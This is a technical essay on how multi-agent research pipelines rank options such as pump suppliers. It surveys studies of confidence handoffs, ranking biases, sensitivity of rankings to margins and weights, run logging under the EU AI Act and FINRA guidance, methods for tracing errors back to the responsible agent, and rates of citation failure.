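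Training can produce better confidence estimates. In *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of small Qwen3-8B agents to answer questions that require several facts. One agent answers part of the question and passes on its answer with an estimated probability that it is correct. The other can search further before giving the final answer. These pairs answered 59.0% of questions correctly, compared with 47.5% for pairs trained without the probability and 50.5% for a single trained agent. When the researchers hid the probability from a trained pair, accuracy fell to 50.0%.

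An agent that only ranks would probably gain less from the probabilities, because the receiving agents used low ones as a cue to search more. When the second agent only reviewed a finished answer to a logic question, hiding the probability lowered accuracy only slightly, from 76.6% to 76.3%. An unreliable probability can do more harm than a missing one. Replacing the probability with a random number in the same setup lowered accuracy to 73.9%. In another design, where two agents reported to a third, leaving out the main calibration step in the third agent's training cut accuracy to 51.8%, below the 54.8% of a system that passed no probabilities.

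Fan and colleagues also tested longer chains. When agents didn't pass on probabilities, the Brier score (here a single squared error per answer) rose from 0.52 after two handoffs to 0.67 after three. After three handoffs, only 17% of answers were right, and an agent that always claimed 90% confidence would have scored about the same. When agents did pass on probabilities, the score was 0.19 after two handoffs and 0.17 after three. The 0.17 is less impressive than it looks, because only 20% of those answers were right and a constant forecast of 20% would have scored 0.16.

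An agent may learn which questions are hard more easily than it learns to notice that a particular attempt has gone wrong. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained a 7B model to predict whether it would complete tasks in simulated homes, text games and shops. Before training, the model's confidence was little better than chance at separating successes from failures, and training improved it considerably. Most of the gain came from recognising, at the first step, which tasks it would fail. The model still had difficulty telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A researcher agent trained this way might learn that pump reliability is hard to establish but still not notice that it has misread A's product page.

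## What goes wrong in the ranking step itself

The ranking agent can produce a bad ranking even from a correct summary that keeps all its caveats. It has to decide what each criterion means, compare the options and combine the results, and it can make mistakes in any of these steps.

### How agents interpret the criteria

A buyer who asks for "reliable" pumps leaves the agent to decide what to measure. Suppose the research summary lists pump A as failing once every two years and taking six days to repair, and pump B as failing once a year and taking one day. The agent could rank A first by counting failures, or B first by counting days out of service, since A loses an average of three days a year and B loses one.

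Sharma and Suchdev (2026), in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, had two agents compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses over the next five years. One used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and the other Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Each agent ran 18 times, with six prompts requesting special attention to long-term growth, six requesting special attention to resilience, and six stating no priority. Neither agent ever asked what growth or resilience meant. Of the 24 reports with a stated priority, 21 focused on it, so most would have passed a check that the agent had followed the request.

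Only six of the growth reports identified one company as having stronger growth prospects. In four of them, the OpenAI agent considered risk or predictability and chose Microsoft. In the other two, the Anthropic agent looked at how fast each company was growing and chose Alphabet. All nine resilience reports that identified a more resilient company chose Microsoft, but the OpenAI agent's reason was lower exposure to economic and advertising cycles, and the Anthropic agent's was credit ratings.

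Six reports on one pair of companies, all from one day, are very little evidence. The agents also did their own research. The OpenAI agent opened company documents while the Anthropic agent worked from search results, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Rankers also disagree when they have the same evidence. Arat and Sefer (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools*, gave GPT-5.4-mini and a small specialised ranking model the same 100 passages for each of 123 search queries. GPT-5.4-mini's top three picks were relevant 74% of the time, and the specialised model's 69%. The two top-three lists had an average overlap of 0.23, on a scale where one shared passage scores 0.2 and two score 0.5. Every query had at least five highly relevant passages, so the rankers could pick different passages and both be right. Similarly, two agents that disagree about the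 best supplier may both have found a good one.

If the brief doesn't specify the ranking criteria, the agent can follow Sharma and Suchdev's suggestion and show the buyer its proposed criteria before the research begins, so that the buyer can change them.

### Order, wording and length

The order of the options can decide a close choice. In *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026), agents chose between two software tools with identical listings. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, picked the first one about 86% of the time. In an earlier exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first one 21% of the time. Order stopped affecting GPT-5.4-nano's choice when one tool clearly didn't cover the region or language the task required. A and B are 0.1 points apart, so they are much more like the identical listings than like that clear mismatch.

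Shopping agents show similar effects. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), 13 of 17 models were sensitive to order when the products were otherwise matched, and they usually favoured the second one they viewed. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found meaningful position effects even when agents were told to ignore position.

Some current models do much better. *Decision Models as Rerankers* (2026) compared rankings of search results before and after shuffling the candidates. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, Gemini Decision 1's score changed by at most 0.004 on any of three test sets, while Perplexity Flash v1.2's changed by 0.026 to 0.037. These are averages, so individual rankings could have improved or worsened by more. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models were less biased and that step-by-step reasoning helped almost all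 models. A team can test its own ranking agent with one extra run that lists the suppliers in reverse order.

In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026), models became less accurate and picked early options more often as lists grew from 5 to 160 options. Most of the models were small open ones, and each list had one correct option. Adding irrelevant text to the prompt didn't have the same effect, so the number of options mattered more than the length of the input. Comparing small groups and advancing the winners raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at 160 options by about 20 percentage points, as did combining its answers from several shuffled versions of the list.

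The order of the evidence can matter too. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026), models processed many items at once, and every model's accuracy differed by at least 40 points between the best and worst orderings. The models generally did best when items pointing to the majority answer came first. The researchers chose these orderings to expose the effect, so an ordinary summary would probably cause smaller swings.

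Sales language also influences agents, even when it makes no checkable claim. When Wang added praise such as "world-class" to one of two tool listings, that tool's share of picks rose by about 43 percentage points. Praise also made GPT-5.4-nano more likely to pick tools whose numeric limit was too small for the task, raising the rate from 16% to 51%. The model chose the capable tool 49% of the time from prose listings with praise, 84% when Wang removed the praise, and 88% when Wang also put the limits in separate fields. A researcher agent that leaves out the praise therefore gets most of the benefit.

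Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the effects of wording in money. They added a sentence to one of two matched products and raised its price until the agent chose it only half the time. Six kinds of wording each won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but their value ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. Some of the sentences gave the agent real information, such as the number of previous buyers. But "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" state the same fact, and the positive version still earned one of the largest premiums. Most of the models were older ones, such as GPT-4o. A researcher agent that copies each supplier's own wording could bias the ranking in this way even if everything it reports is true.

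Longer entries may also have an advantage. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), the longer of two summaries won about 74% of decided comparisons, although it was only 13 to 14 words longer on average. The longer summary may often have been the better one. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separated the effect of length from that of quality by padding some answers and cutting content from others. Three judge models preferred the padded versions, while Claude slightly preferred the originals. Giving every supplier the same fields and a similar amount of text would remove much of this risk.

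### When preferences form a cycle

A ranking agent that compares options in pairs may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested preferences between long answers and found such cycles at rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

Even a sensible-looking rule can produce a cycle. *TAME* (2026) gives an example that works equally well with three suppliers:

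| Supplier | Reliability | Cost | Delivery | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 9 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| E | 3 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| F | 6 | 3 | 9 | 6 |

If the supplier that scores higher on more criteria wins each pair, E beats D, F beats E and D beats F. The same rule gives no cycle for the pump suppliers, but it puts C first, because C beats both A and B on cost and delivery. The weighted total puts C last. An agent that counts advantages instead of weighing them can therefore pick the buyer's worst option even when every score is correct.

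Many inconsistencies are milder than a full cycle. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found that most arose when a model couldn't distinguish A from B or B from C but did distinguish A from C. This can be reasonable, because two small differences may add up to one large enough to notice.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a standard formula to count cycles. If a model compares every pair of n options and option i wins s_i comparisons, the number of three-way cycles is

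T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s_i(s_i − 1)/2

The coefficient of consistency is then

ζ = 1 − T/T_max

where T_max is the largest possible number of cycles for n options. Suppose five suppliers win 4, 2, 2, 2 and 0 comparisons. There are ten groups of three, the sum is 9 and T is 1. T_max is 5, so ζ is 0.8. The only cycle is among the three middle suppliers, so the winner is still clear. With five options, a judge that tossed coins would average 0.5, so a middling score means little on a short list.

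A model can be consistent within a run and still produce a different ranking in the next. Pokharel and colleagues had three small open models rank households for housing and patients for emergency care. Llama was the most consistent within a run on all four datasets. Qwen was the least consistent on three of them, but its rankings changed least between runs. Neither measure can detect a mistake that a model makes every time.

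### Rankings made from summaries

Summaries may change which item ranks first while leaving most of the order intact. In *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments*, Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o judge how relevant documents were to search queries, using either the full text or a summary of about 80 or 120 tokens. They used these judgments to rank 37 search systems on one collection and 59 on another, then compared the results with rankings based on human judgments.

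The table uses two measures of agreement with the human ranking. Kendall's τ covers the whole order and runs from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). Rank-biased overlap runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the top places.

| What GPT-4o read | τ, 37 systems | τ, 59 systems | Overlap, 37 systems | Overlap, 59 systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80-token summaries | 0.922 | 0.937 | 0.845 | 0.698 |
| 120-token summaries | 0.910 | 0.929 | 0.771 | 0.694 |
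| Full documents | 0.892 | 0.938 | 0.887 | 0.792 |

The summaries preserved the overall order about as well as the full documents did, but agreement was lower at the top, which is the part a buyer cares about. But with mean average precision, another common way to score the search systems, the summaries matched the human ranking better than the full documents did, including at the top.

The test was also easy. The documents in these two collections were already short, so the summaries cut the total input only from 3.2 to 3.1 million tokens on one and from 4.1 to 3.8 million on the other. A real researcher agent compresses its sources far more. Each system's rank also depended on many judgments, so individual errors could cancel out, whereas a supplier's rank may depend on a single claim.

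### Correct facts, misapplied rules

An agent may know that option A's certificate has expired and that this rules A out, yet still rank A first. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) studies this mistake in seventeen fast systems that choose from a list without writing out any reasoning, and in GPT-6.1, which reasons first.

In one experiment, each model received a log of events and four ordered rules, and had to apply the first rule whose condition held. JEV, a commercial decision model, answered separate questions about the facts in the log almost perfectly but chose the right action only 79.1% of the time. In 125 of its 251 errors, it skipped a rule that applied and used a later one that also applied. In another 103, it acted on a true fact that had nothing to do with the rules.

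The table shows how often three of the models chose the right action under different conditions. In the second column, the log also included the model's own answers about the facts. In the last column, ordinary code applied the rules to those answers.

| Model | Log only | Log and own answers | Correct facts only | Own answers, rules applied by code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 79.1% | 96.8% | 100% | 99.6% |
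| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.7% | 95.5% | 99.4% | 98.7% |
| GPT-6.1 | 92.8% | 93.1% | 100% | – |

Gathering the facts in one place nearly solved the problem for the two fast models, which supports splitting research from ranking. But each model supplied its own facts, so the result supports a separate reading step more than a separate researcher agent. GPT-6.1 gained almost nothing because most of its errors were misreadings, which it repeated when supplying the facts.

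The benefit was also much smaller on more realistic tasks, where correct answers to the reading questions added 2.9 to 7.1 points for most of the fast systems and 1.3 for GPT-6.1. True but incomplete facts could lower accuracy. In some household tasks, the agent had seen one of the objects it needed but not another. Adding a list of correct facts that included the places it hadn't searched cut Gemma-4-31B's accuracy from 65.9% to 34.1%, because the model went searching instead of fetching the object it had already seen.

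### The ranking margin

A formula for the ranking margin shows how large an error in each score the order can survive. If w_j is the weight of criterion j, and a_j and b_j are the scores of A and B, the margin is

M = Σ w_j(a_j − b_j)

For the two leading pump suppliers,

M = 0.5(8 − 7) + 0.3(6 − 8) + 0.2(7 − 6) = 0.1

If A's score on one criterion is too high by d, correcting it reduces A's margin M by w_j × d, where w_j is the criterion's weight. The two suppliers then tie if d = M/w_j, and correcting a larger error reverses their order. For A's reliability score, the error that produces a tie is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 points, the same as in the original scorecard. The table gives the error in a single score that would produce a tie for each pair.

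| Pair | Margin | Reliability | Cost | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B over C | 0.3 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| A over C | 0.4 | 0.80 | 1.33 | 2.00 |

Whole-number scores are too coarse for margins this small. If an 8 can stand for anything from 7.5 to 8.5, rounding can change the gap between two totals by up to a full point, ten times A's lead. If every value in those ranges is equally likely and the scores are independent, the probability that A's true total is higher than B's is only about 65%, even before allowing for uncertainty in the inputs. Decimals would help only if the evidence could justify the difference between a 7.8 and an 8.0.

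The weights can matter as much as the scores. *HugSelect* (2026), a system for choosing AI models, varies its weights by 20% to see whether the top recommendation changes. Suppose the pump buyer cuts the weight on reliability from 0.5 to 0.4 and splits the freed 0.1 between cost and delivery in proportion to their current weights, raising them to 0.36 and 0.24. The totals become 7.16 for C, 7.12 for B and 7.04 for A, which reverses the original order. A comes first only if reliability's weight is above about 0.44, which matters if the buyer picked 0.5 just because it was a round number.

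### Asking for a ranking or for scores

If the ranking agent returns only "A, B, C", nobody can calculate the margins between suppliers or tell whether the agent used the weights. If it returns a score for each supplier on each criterion, code can calculate the totals and try other weights without calling the model again. Ranking by total score also prevents cycles, in which A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A.

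In *SCURank* (Wang, Lin and Kao, 2026), a model splits competing summaries of an article into single facts, and code does all the scoring. The code groups matching facts, gives more credit to those that appear often, adjusts for length and ranks the summaries. Small models trained on these rankings generally did slightly better than those trained on a language model's direct rankings. But using the same rule to rank suppliers would be dangerous, because it would reward A for the three pages that repeat the manufacturer's claim.

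Scores have a weakness of their own, which is that a model may apply the scale differently from one option to the next. *From Weights to Words* (2026) therefore prefers comparisons. A model judges each pair twice, with the order swapped, and code discards any verdict that changes. The code then fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a strength θ such that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(θ_B − θ_A))

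Strengths fitted to pairwise comparisons always give a consistent order, even if some comparisons form a cycle. *Who can we trust?* (2026) cites earlier work in which comparisons were more stable than absolute scores and closer to human judgments.

However, comparisons require far more model calls than direct scores. The method uses about 30 calls per option on each criterion, so ranking 60 suppliers on five criteria would take about 9,000 calls, compared with 300 for direct scores. Comparisons can also hide the size of a difference. A careful model will choose A over B on cost every time, whether A is one dollar cheaper or a thousand. A fixed formula in code is therefore better for prices, delivery times and failure rates. Comparisons are more useful for criteria with no natural unit, such as the quality of a supplier's technical support.

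## Tracing a ranking back to its sources and to the agent at fault

The ranking margin identifies the score that put a supplier first, but not where that score came from. If supplier A leads because it scored 8 for reliability, an auditor has to find the summary sentence that led to the 8 and the pages that sentence was based on. If something went wrong, the auditor also has to find which agent introduced the error. To do this, the auditor needs a run log, which is the stored record of every input, output and tool call in one run.

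### What the run log has to hold

To trace A's score, an auditor needs:

- the text of every page as the researcher agent retrieved it, since the live page may have changed or disappeared
- the exact input and output of each agent, including its instructions
- the citations in each output, in a form that still leads to a stored page
- the name and version of each model
- every score and weight, and the code that combined them

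The search queries and unopened results are also worth keeping, because they are the only evidence of what the researcher agent passed over.

Hirsch and colleagues, who developed a method for tracing errors in research reports, had to write separate software to extract this information from each of the three systems they studied. In AI-Q, subagents send some of their work to the orchestrator as messages and save the rest in files that the orchestrator opens later, so a log of the messages alone would have missed the files. The researchers worked from stored page text because paywalls and changing content can give a second visitor a different page. They had no stored pages for TrajectoryKit's search snippets, so they couldn't test those snippets.

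A model may read only part of a retrieved page. MS-Agent's page summariser, for example, reads at most 50,000 characters. A recall notice past that limit would be in the stored text but not in any model's input, so the log needs to include both the stored text and the input each model received.

### Record-keeping rules

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs have to help identify risks, support monitoring after a system goes on the market, and let the organisations that use it monitor its operation. The requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the first date from 2 August 2026, according to the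 National Law Review, which names employment, education and credit assessment among the Annex III uses. The requirement would therefore probably cover a pipeline that ranks job applicants but not one that ranks pump suppliers.

The Act gives a minimum list of log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. As aai-institute's *Record keeping* explains, developers of other systems have to work out what to record from the system's purpose and risks. A pipeline could therefore log many events but not the page text that a trace needs. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough when people and AI share work, because many failures come from unclear delegation or from people not exercising oversight. For a ranking, that would mean also recording who set the weights and whether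 anyone questioned the result.

FINRA, which regulates brokerage firms in the United States, warned in *GenAI*, part of its December 2025 oversight report, that complicated multi-step reasoning by agents can make outcomes hard to trace or explain. It suggested storing prompts and outputs, recording which model version a firm used and when, and considering how to track agents' actions. These are suggestions, but FINRA's existing rules on supervision and recordkeeping apply to AI as to any other tool. Almazora (2026) reports in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* that the December 2026 edition again raises "limited auditability" and recommends detailed activity logs. A quarter of FINRA's member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

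### Testing one agent against its own input

The usual way to check a research report is to compare each sentence with the pages it cites. That can reveal an unsupported sentence, but not which agent is responsible. Hirsch and colleagues instead compare what an agent wrote with what that agent received. They assume the input is correct, so an agent that accurately repeats a mistake in its input passes the check.

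The test handles one sentence at a time, and a language model (GPT-5 mini) makes the judgments:

1. The model copies out every passage in the agent's input that supports the sentence. Code confirms that each passage appears there word for word. If the passages together don't fully support the sentence, the error is a *hallucination*.
2. The model identifies which citations belong to each passage.
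3. Passages without citations drop out. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is *uncited input reliance*.
4. The model identifies the sentence's own citations, which may be in a nearby sentence. If there are none, the error is *uncited output*.
5. Only passages whose citations all appear among the sentence's own remain. If these no longer support the sentence, the error is *insufficient citations*. Otherwise the sentence passes.

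The test is simpler for snippets that an agent copies from a page, and consists of checking whether the full page supports them. Even an exact copy can mislead, for instance if it stops just before "under suitable conditions".

The method traces an error backwards from a sentence in the final report that needs a citation but isn't supported by the pages it cites. It first tests the agent that wrote the sentence. If that agent fails, the method attributes the error to it and stops. If the agent passes, the test has already identified the passages behind the sentence, so the method repeats the test on whichever agent wrote them. The search continues until an agent fails or it reaches a stored page.

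### Tracing "A is the most reliable supplier"

Suppose the researcher agent's summary says that A's pumps run for five years without major repairs, B's for four and C's for three. It cites sources for each figure and says that three sources confirm A's figure. The ranking agent writes "A is the most reliable supplier" and cites the three pages about A: the distributor's catalogue, the trade directory and the blog.

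The method might skip this sentence, because it ignores sentences that don't need a citation and its instructions exempt conclusions drawn from earlier statements. Anyone auditing a ranking should override that exemption, because the buyer acts on the conclusion.

The first test compares the ranking agent's sentence with the summary. "Most reliable" is a comparison, so step 1 has to find the figures for all three suppliers, and it does. All three figures have citations, so the sentence also passes step 3. Step 5 excludes the figures for B and C because the sentence doesn't cite their pages. A's five years alone can't show that A is more reliable than B, so the verdict is insufficient citations. The method attributes the error to the ranking agent and stops.

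The search has found a real fault but missed the serious one, which is that the summary dropped the manufacturer's "should". It would find that fault only if the ranking agent cited the pages for all three suppliers. The ranking agent's sentence would then pass, and the next test would compare the summary's statement about A with the stored pages. Those pages contain the hedges, so they don't fully support the statement. The search would this time classify the fault as a hallucination and attribute it to the researcher agent.

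Small changes to the same run lead to different verdicts:

| What happened | Verdict | Agent blamed |
|---|---|---|
| The summary has no figure for C | Hallucination | Ranking |
| The summary gives B's figure without a citation | Uncited input reliance | Ranking |
| The ranking agent leaves out all citations | Uncited output | Ranking |
| The ranking agent cites only the pages about A | Insufficient citations | Ranking |
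| The ranking agent cites everything, but the summary dropped "should" | Hallucination | Researcher |
| The summary kept "should", but the ranking agent ignored it | Hallucination | Ranking |

Under the method's rules, an agent should not use information that arrives without a citation. In the second row, the fault therefore lies with the ranking agent, even though the researcher agent left out the citation.

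The last two rows also depend on the judge detecting a single missing word. Its instructions count a statement as fully supported if the documents support "most information" in it. A judge could reasonably rate "the pumps run for five years" as fully supported when the page says only that they should run that long.

### Results for three research systems

Hirsch and colleagues applied the method to reports on 20 questions. They sampled up to ten sentences per agent for each question, and separately traced the errors that reached the final reports. Among statements that needed a citation, the share supported by their cited sources (citation recall) was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. The table leaves out AI-Q's planner and the copied snippets.

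| System and agent | Sampled sentences with an error | Share of traced final errors |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q, search answers | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| AI-Q, researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| AI-Q, orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| MS-Agent, page summaries | 0.9% | 0% |
| MS-Agent, researcher | 46.6% | 0% |
| MS-Agent, reporter (first draft) | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| MS-Agent, orchestrator (final edits) | 16.8% | 52.6% |
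| TrajectoryKit, page summaries | 14.9% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit, researcher | 50.0% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit, orchestrator | 92.5% | 100% |

Most of the sentences sampled from AI-Q's researcher were wrong, yet the orchestrator was blamed for most of the final errors. These findings can both be true for several reasons.

Many sentences in the researcher's notes never reach the report, and others reach it and turn out to have support. The researcher reads snippets and search answers, so a statement that isn't in them counts as a hallucination even if the full page contains it. The check on the final report uses the full page, where the support appears, so there is no error to trace. Similarly, the researcher's notes didn't support parts of an orchestrator sentence about Japanese consumers' willingness to pay for food safety, but the cited study discussed some of those points.

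The search also stops at the last agent that made an error in the sentence. If the researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the search identifies only the orchestrator as at fault.

Suppose the notes contain 100 sentences, 71 of them faulty. Fifty of the faulty sentences never reach the report, and the full pages support another 12, which leaves 9. The orchestrator drops the citations from 5 of these, so the search traces only 4 to the researcher. If the orchestrator makes 17 other errors, the search traces 22 of the 26 errors, or 85%, to the orchestrator.

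So a perfect orchestrator would remove less than the full 84.7% of the errors, because some of the researcher's mistakes would then be exposed. In the extreme case, TrajectoryKit, the researcher made errors in half of its sampled sentences but received none of the blame, probably because the orchestrator failed so often that the search rarely went back as far as the researcher.

Some types of error are more serious than others. About 70% of the errors traced to AI-Q's orchestrator were citation errors, which leave a reader unable to check a statement that the orchestrator's input did support. Hallucinations made up about 31% of all traced errors in AI-Q, 11% in MS-Agent and 95% in TrajectoryKit. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real source. Its reports still scored close to MS-Agent's on a general measure of report quality, so a team that relies on such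 a score could easily miss the problem.

Vague wording can also hide a fabricated claim. AI-Q's researcher made up a procedure for scheduling computer capacity on Google's cloud service, including commands, and cited the official documentation. The orchestrator reduced this to a general remark about scheduled limits, which the notes supported. A ranking agent that turns a false repair figure into "A has a strong service record" would hide the error in the same way.

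Agents that summarised one page at a time made the fewest errors, even with a small model. MS-Agent's page summaries, written by GPT-5 nano, had errors in 0.9% of sampled sentences, while AI-Q's search answers, which combine several pages, had errors in 62.0%. The two systems use different models and software, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests having the researcher agent summarise each supplier's pages one by one before combining them.

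*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead assigns blame to decisive steps, meaning those where correcting the step and letting the run continue would have prevented the failure. A false repair figure that put supplier A first would be decisive, unlike a missing citation that didn't affect the ranking. This test is closer to what a buyer wants to know, but it takes extra runs, and one failure can have several decisive steps.

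Failure attribution methods usually report how often they find the right agent and how often they find the right step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that finding the agent is the coarser measure, since a method can pick the right agent but the wrong step. With only two agents, random guessing finds the right one half the time, so a useful trace has to identify the faulty sentence as well.

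### Two fixes for AI-Q

Based on their results, Hirsch and colleagues tested two small changes separately on 50 questions. The first replaced the researcher's notes with the snippets from the pages those notes cited, so the orchestrator read short extracts, each from a single page. The second added "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations" to the orchestrator's prompt. The table gives averages with standard errors. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to.

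| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Snippets instead of notes | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
| Citation instruction | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

Both changes raised citation recall by about five points, which the researchers call substantial. But if the versions' sampling errors are independent, the standard error of each difference is between five and six points, so gains of this size could easily be due to chance. All three versions answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison might be more precise, but the paper doesn't give one. The best-supported gain, 6.5 points of precision from using snippets, is still less than two standard errors.

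The traces give some further evidence that the instruction worked as intended. Sentences with no citation fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors. The orchestrator's share of all traced errors fell from 84.7% to 77.0%, and the researcher's rose from 14.8% to 23.0%. The researcher's share could have risen because the orchestrator made fewer errors, or because the orchestrator's mistakes had been hiding some of the researcher's, so the rise doesn't mean that the researcher got worse.

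In a ranking pipeline, the first change would give the ranking agent the passages about each supplier instead of the researcher agent's account of them. Code can do this without another model call.

### Agreement with human annotators

To check the method, graduate students labelled 50 sentences from AI-Q's reports. Two students labelled each sentence, and a third settled any disagreement. The method gave the same label as the students 76% of the time. Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.62. The students' κ with each other, before the third settled disagreements, was 0.71, so people also find some of these cases difficult.

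With only 50 sentences, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 86%. The students also marked the passages they had relied on, and the method picked the same ones for 75% of the relevant sentences. This matters because the backward search follows those passages from one agent to the next. If each verdict is right 76% of the time and errors are independent, two consecutive verdicts are both right only 58% of the time. The method is therefore better at finding patterns across hundreds of sentences than at proving which agent was at fault in one ranking. A person should check the trace of any claim that determines the ranking.

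The researchers also left tables out of their analysis, so they did not test entries like the 8 in the reliability column. This is a serious gap for a ranking. One workaround is to have the ranking agent write a sentence with citations for each score, such as "A scores 8 because its pumps run for five years without major repairs". An auditor can test that sentence, although it may not give the real reason for the 8.

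### How often citations fail

A citation can fail because the page doesn't exist, covers a different topic, or covers the right topic but doesn't support the claim. The last problem is now the most common.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses cited by ten systems. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% didn't load. The Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no record of 3% to 13%, so the models had probably invented most of these. Gemini 2.5 Pro's research agent had the highest rate of invented addresses, at 13.3%. The rate for OpenAI's research agent was 3.5%, and most of its broken links were to real pages that had gone offline.

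A run log helps with both problems. An auditor can read the stored page text if a link is dead, and code can reject any cited address that no agent retrieved. A link checker works well even without a log. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links, the share of broken links fell below 1% for each, including a drop from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1. The much smaller GPT-5 nano still had 7.5%, because it kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged.

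A working link is weak evidence that the cited page supports the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer research questions with citations, then fetched each cited page and had a language model compare it with the claim. The table shows results for five of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
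| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

The last column may be too harsh. When a passage ends with a citation, the software applies that citation to every earlier uncited sentence in the passage, including some the model may not have meant it to cover. The software also counts uncertain cases as unsupported.

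Raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150 let the models search more, but the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The results for links and relevance hardly changed. A team that gives its researcher agent a larger search budget should therefore check whether the extra pages improve the ranking or just add doubtful citations.

Newer systems still vary widely. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scored nine research systems from 0 to 100 on the quality of their sources and how well these supported the reports. ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-6 scored 86.1, Claude Research with Claude Opus 5 scored 69.6, and Qwen Deep Research scored 39.6. These scores aren't percentages of supported citations, and the automatic evaluator was least reliable on evidence, where it matched people's preferences for only 47 of 80 pairs of reports.

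Invented sources are becoming rare in some tools, but subtler errors remain, and checking only that each cited paper exists would not catch them. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) found no invented references in its scored searches or in the reviews the tools wrote, but it did find wrong titles and page numbers, altered quotations, and a referee's comment quoted as if it came from the article. In *BizSage* (2026), about 40% of one system's valid citations were to papers from unrelated fields.

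Models also overstate what real sources contain. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), independent checks rejected 26 of 38 claims that a supplied paper was a near match for a new research question. The same systems did better when asked to check the claims, rejecting 21 of the 26 wrong ones and keeping 9 of the 12 right ones. The researcher agent could overstate a source in the same way by citing a test of supplier A's previous pump as evidence about the current one.

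Separate checkers look promising. In *ScientistCrew* (2026), the researchers deliberately pointed some citations at the wrong paper. Over three repetitions, the citation checker caught all of these and flagged none of the unaltered ones. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, though.

Asking for exact quotations makes checking easier still, because code can search the stored page for the quoted words. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested this with medical questions. All of Claude Opus 5's quotations matched the source, compared with 69.0% of those from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model. An exact quotation may still not support the claim, so a model or a person has to judge whether it does.

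### What a perfect trace still misses

The backward search starts from a sentence in the output, so it can't detect omissions. If the researcher agent never mentions a recall of A's pumps, there is no sentence about the recall to trace. An auditor can use the log to narrow down the cause. If the recall notice is among the stored pages, the agent retrieved it and left it out. If the notice appears only in the search results, the agent didn't open it. If it appears in neither place, the auditor has to search the web independently to discover it.

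A trace can also end at three pages that share one source. If the summary accurately reports the claims about A's pumps in the catalogue, the directory and the blog, every agent passes, because the test doesn't compare the pages with each other. An evidence record that counts independent origins is needed to catch this. The method also doesn't test whether the manufacturer is right.

An auditor also has to trust the log. Wang and colleagues' June 2026 survey of tools for tracing agents found that few systems reported any protection against later changes to the log. A common safeguard stores a code with each entry, calculated from that entry and the one before it, so that altering an old entry breaks every code that follows. An auditor can use such a log to prove that nobody edited A's score of 8 after the run, but not that the score was justified.

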